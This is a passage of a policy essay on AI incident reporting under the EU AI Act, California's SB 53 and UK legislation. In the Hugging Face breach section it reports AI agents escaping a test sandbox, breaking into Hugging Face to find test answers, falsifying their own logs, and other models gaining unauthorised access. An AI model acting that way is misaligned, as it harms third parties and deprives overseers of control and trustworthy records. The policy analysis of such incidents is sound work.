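Even then, the rules will not cover many existing tools. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private recruiter could therefore keep using an old, unmodified CV-screening tool without its maker ever having to report an incident.

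The two jurisdictions also define the reportable event very differently. The AI Act as passed in 2024 counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination in CV screening could qualify, but near misses do not.

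SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain that three require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A biased CV tool falls well outside all four. The reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

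### The Hugging Face breach

Within months, an incident at OpenAI tested these rules. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to find the test answers. At least one of the models involved was unreleased. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

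California did not require a report. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to SB 53 excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, while this one was designed to measure hacking. They think the greater obstacle was the need to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. They object that a company would often have to investigate an incident before it could tell whether it had to report it. The report itself need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

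Another SB 53 requirement might have helped. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the state receives summaries only of what the developer chose to assess.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe. But the reporting rules there do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI (September 2026).

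Outside researchers investigated, but OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned much more about the agents than about the company.

The disclosure prompted at least one competitor, Anthropic, to review its own security tests. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). This is a small piece of evidence that sharing reports helps to uncover other incidents. It also shows that a capable developer can overlook serious incidents until it has a reason to search for them.

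The breach also exposes a gap in the Institute's approach. *Safe before sale* lists incident disclosure under post-market monitoring, but this incident happened during internal testing. Usage figures would not have helped much either, because even one break-in of this kind needs investigating, however many tests end safely. GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on what data developers must preserve. The data preservation rules seem especially important because the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

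GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to confirm the fixes. Of its seven recommendations, this is the closest to the hospital evidence. Another is to test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. These could reduce the fear of penalties that the Institute identified in 2023, but they might weaken accountability if the protection is too generous. A reasonable version would prevent regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its own prompt report, but leave it liable to anyone its system had harmed.

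## How the UK Government and Parliament responded

By early December 2026 the Government had not adopted any of the Ada Lovelace Institute's main proposals in full. It still relied mostly on voluntary agreements with AI companies, although in October it had asked Parliament for new powers over AI used in essential services. Two parliamentary committees wanted the Government to go much further.

| Proposal | Government's position in early December 2026 | Result |
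|---|---|---|
| Public national repository of AI harms and failures | Considering how essential services could report incidents and near misses; October plans do not mention a public repository | Unanswered |
| Compulsory disclosure by developers | Seeking powers over AI that essential services depend on; usage data remains voluntary | Adopted in part, if the powers become law |
| Central body to work with regulators and developers | AISI tests models and a taskforce advises the Prime Minister, but no single body coordinates regulation | Adopted in part |
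| Regulator with powers over developers | The business secretary opposes a new law on advanced AI | Rejected for now |

### Voluntary testing without an AI bill

In July 2023 the Institute suggested that the Government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in funding, could run the pilot projects and look for obstacles to enforcing existing law, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The taskforce became AISI later that year and concentrated on testing advanced models. This testing is valuable, but it does not produce the regular figures on harms that the pilots were meant to provide.

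Ministers were also trying to relax some existing duties. Computer Weekly reports that the Institute objected to a data protection bill that would have stopped requiring impact assessments for high-risk processing of personal data, leaving regulators with fewer documents to request. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

*MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that, before the 2024 general election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next Government to identify any developers that had refused AISI pre-release access to their models, contrary to their voluntary agreement at the November 2023 summit. Labour won the election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced an AI bill. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one peer contrasted the Government's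 cyber security legislation with its hesitation over AI safety, and thought that the UK feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Pressure grew in the autumn after reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded with a written statement to the Commons on 12 October. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the UK could not leave it to AI developers alone to judge how dangerous their systems were and to control them.

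AISI still relied on persuasion for access to models. Narayan described weeks of work with developers and the US government to keep that access, including discussions at the United Nations General Assembly. By then AISI was testing the latest models, among them Gemini 4 Argon.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Government decided to deal with AI incidents through the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to UK Parliament's page on the bill, it concerns the security of systems that people rely on to carry out "essential activities". Narayan gave health, energy and drinking water as examples.

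In February, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, had moved an amendment to the Bill's clause on incident reporting. The amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have extended the clause to failures involving machine-learning systems that were of a kind new to the sector, including near misses, where someone had prevented the damage. Eight months later, Narayan announced that the Government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to share lessons from AI incidents.

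On 19 October the Government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI cyber security incidents occur and preventing them from recurring. Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broader powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

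The powers would apply through the supply chain. For example, an energy company might use an American foundation model to help balance its network. On Smith's reading, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, and the Government could then inspect the developer even though it operates abroad. The Bill would almost certainly not cover the same model in a CV-screening tool, because recruitment is not an essential activity under the Bill. The clause would therefore cover some AI incidents, chiefly those that threaten the security of important services, but not the everyday discrimination that a national repository might record.

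Neither account of the clause mentions usage data, but officials would probably need some, since they cannot tell which developers are critical suppliers without knowing which models hospitals and energy companies depend on. If ministers required this information in the detailed rules, the UK would have a small compulsory version of the integration data that Stein and Dunlop called for in 2024. It would show which essential services depend on a model, but not how many people use it elsewhere or what for.

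Much therefore depends on the secondary legislation, on which the Government plans to consult industry. Regulations are easier to amend than an Act, but leaving the detail to them means asking Parliament to approve powers before it knows how ministers will use them. Smith objected that the Government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving probably one day for proper scrutiny. The complaint is fair even if the power to inspect foreign companies is justified.

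The Government is also working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to plan how it would respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than those governments normally prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). However, an emergency team can respond only to incidents it knows about, and Narayan did not announce a general duty on AI companies to report them.

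### What the two committees recommended

The strongest parliamentary support for a new regulator came in September, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee has members from both Houses and several parties. Its inquiry lasted more than a year, received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions.

The Joint Committee concluded that existing protections were "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, so some people who suffer harm have no way to obtain redress. It also found that powerful developers could pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It called for:

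- an AI Bill and a new regulator;
- a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI;
- regulation of other uses according to their risk, with strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights.

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a central body whose main job would be to coordinate the regulators. AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, supplies the expertise such a body would need. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance also leads wider work on AI and reports directly to the Prime Minister. But according to the Joint Committee, nobody was yet coordinating the regulators.

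The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on the most advanced models. In its November report, it observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access, disclose incidents, or act when AISI's safety assessment is less favourable than their own. The Committee therefore wanted statutory access, compulsory incident reporting, and powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Access and reporting would achieve little without those powers, because the Government could only ask a company to fix any problems they revealed.

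Several of the Committee's other recommendations would help the authorities get information or check it. The Committee wanted independent verification of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release and better protection for whistleblowers. It also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It accepted that no single approach would be enough, and asked the Government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

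The Committee presented these measures as good for the economy. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to UK output, and argued that the country would not get the benefits unless people trusted the technology. Narayan, the minister, accepts much of that premise, and told a parliamentary committee in oral evidence that the UK could capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI with trust. The two sides disagree about whether a new law would increase trust enough to justify its costs, and neither side's figures show whether it would.

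Usage data received much less attention. It is not among the Committee's ten gaps, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights does not mention it in its summary. The omission is understandable because a break-in by an AI agent alarms MPs more than missing data on inference volumes. It leaves the Government dependent on voluntary sharing for the figures it would need to calculate incident rates from incident reports.

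It is hard to say how much of this agreement the Ada Lovelace Institute brought about. Neither committee's summary names the Institute, although summaries seldom name witnesses. Narayan's October statement does not mention it either. The Government's funding for *Keeping an eye on AI* was not a response to its findings.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it called the lack of incident reporting in the UK's plans for AI "a concerning gap". The attacks of 2026 gave MPs their own strong reason to ask for compulsory reports.

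In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), the Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said that only the developers and deployers of the agents behind the summer's attacks could bear responsibility, because nobody else could have changed the outcome. The Joint Committee had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier, but may well have based its view on other witnesses' evidence.

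### The case against a national law

At the Labour conference in September, the minister Narayan said there was no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" on superintelligence, the most extreme risk. Narayan claimed that the UK had effectively banned it already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law prevented the training of advanced language models.

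This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in the UK risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training as such. Copyright also gives the UK little power over models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. More importantly, Narayan was talking about building models in Britain, whereas the Institute's monitoring proposals mainly concern the effects of models that people in Britain use, wherever they were built.

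Narayan has not ruled out legislation altogether. "We will legislate wherever necessary", the minister declared in the Cabinet Office's October announcement.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better argument on 6 December, 18 days after the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a national law. He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as no rules. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems.

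The UK has no major developer of general-purpose models, as Smith points out, and it increasingly uses foreign ones for its own defence. In two government pilot programmes, AI helped find and fix 1,352 security vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If developers delayed new models in Britain while attackers elsewhere used them, a law intended to make the country safer could leave its hospitals and power stations more exposed to attack. Britain is also a much smaller market than the US or the EU, so companies would have less reason to fear being excluded from it.

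GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the best available evidence on how likely companies are to stay away. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation. Reynolds is therefore right that regulation can slow access.

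Data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, appears to have caused most of the regulatory delays. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a general index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model immediately. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none in either market for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

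The EU's reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models was in force for the last ten months of the study's data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. This is only mildly encouraging, because the data ends before the EU could enforce the rules, and companies may behave differently when they face fines.

GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation, noting that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models. AISI's loss of access in September fits that pattern, since it happened without any British AI law. These episodes show that avoiding legislation will not by itself secure access. Reynolds could still be right, though, because a White House that already restricts exports might object to a foreign regulator inspecting American companies.

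Reynolds's objection is also much stronger against some of the Institute's proposals than others. A regulator that must approve a model before release can delay it, and a company might launch elsewhere first. Duties to report incidents and supply usage figures need not delay a launch, because the first applies after an incident and the second once there are British customers. A company could still leave the UK to avoid the paperwork, but it would lose its customers there.

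A British scheme would add paperwork costs and could duplicate what companies already do. A large developer may have to report the same event in California and the EU under different definitions and deadlines. OpenAI can afford the lawyers, but a small firm that sells CV-screening software might struggle, particularly if the data protection regulator and a new AI regulator both wanted a report on the same failure. The Government could reduce the burden by accepting copies of foreign reports, sharing one report among British regulators and exempting small firms from reporting all but the most serious cases. Its planned consultation on the cyber clause would be a good place to find out what reporting would cost.

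Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that legal power, which works best for duties on British sales rather than on development abroad.

In polling that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2025, 89% of respondents supported an independent regulator for AI. This does not show that people want companies to hand over usage data or incident reports, or that they would accept slower access to new models in return.
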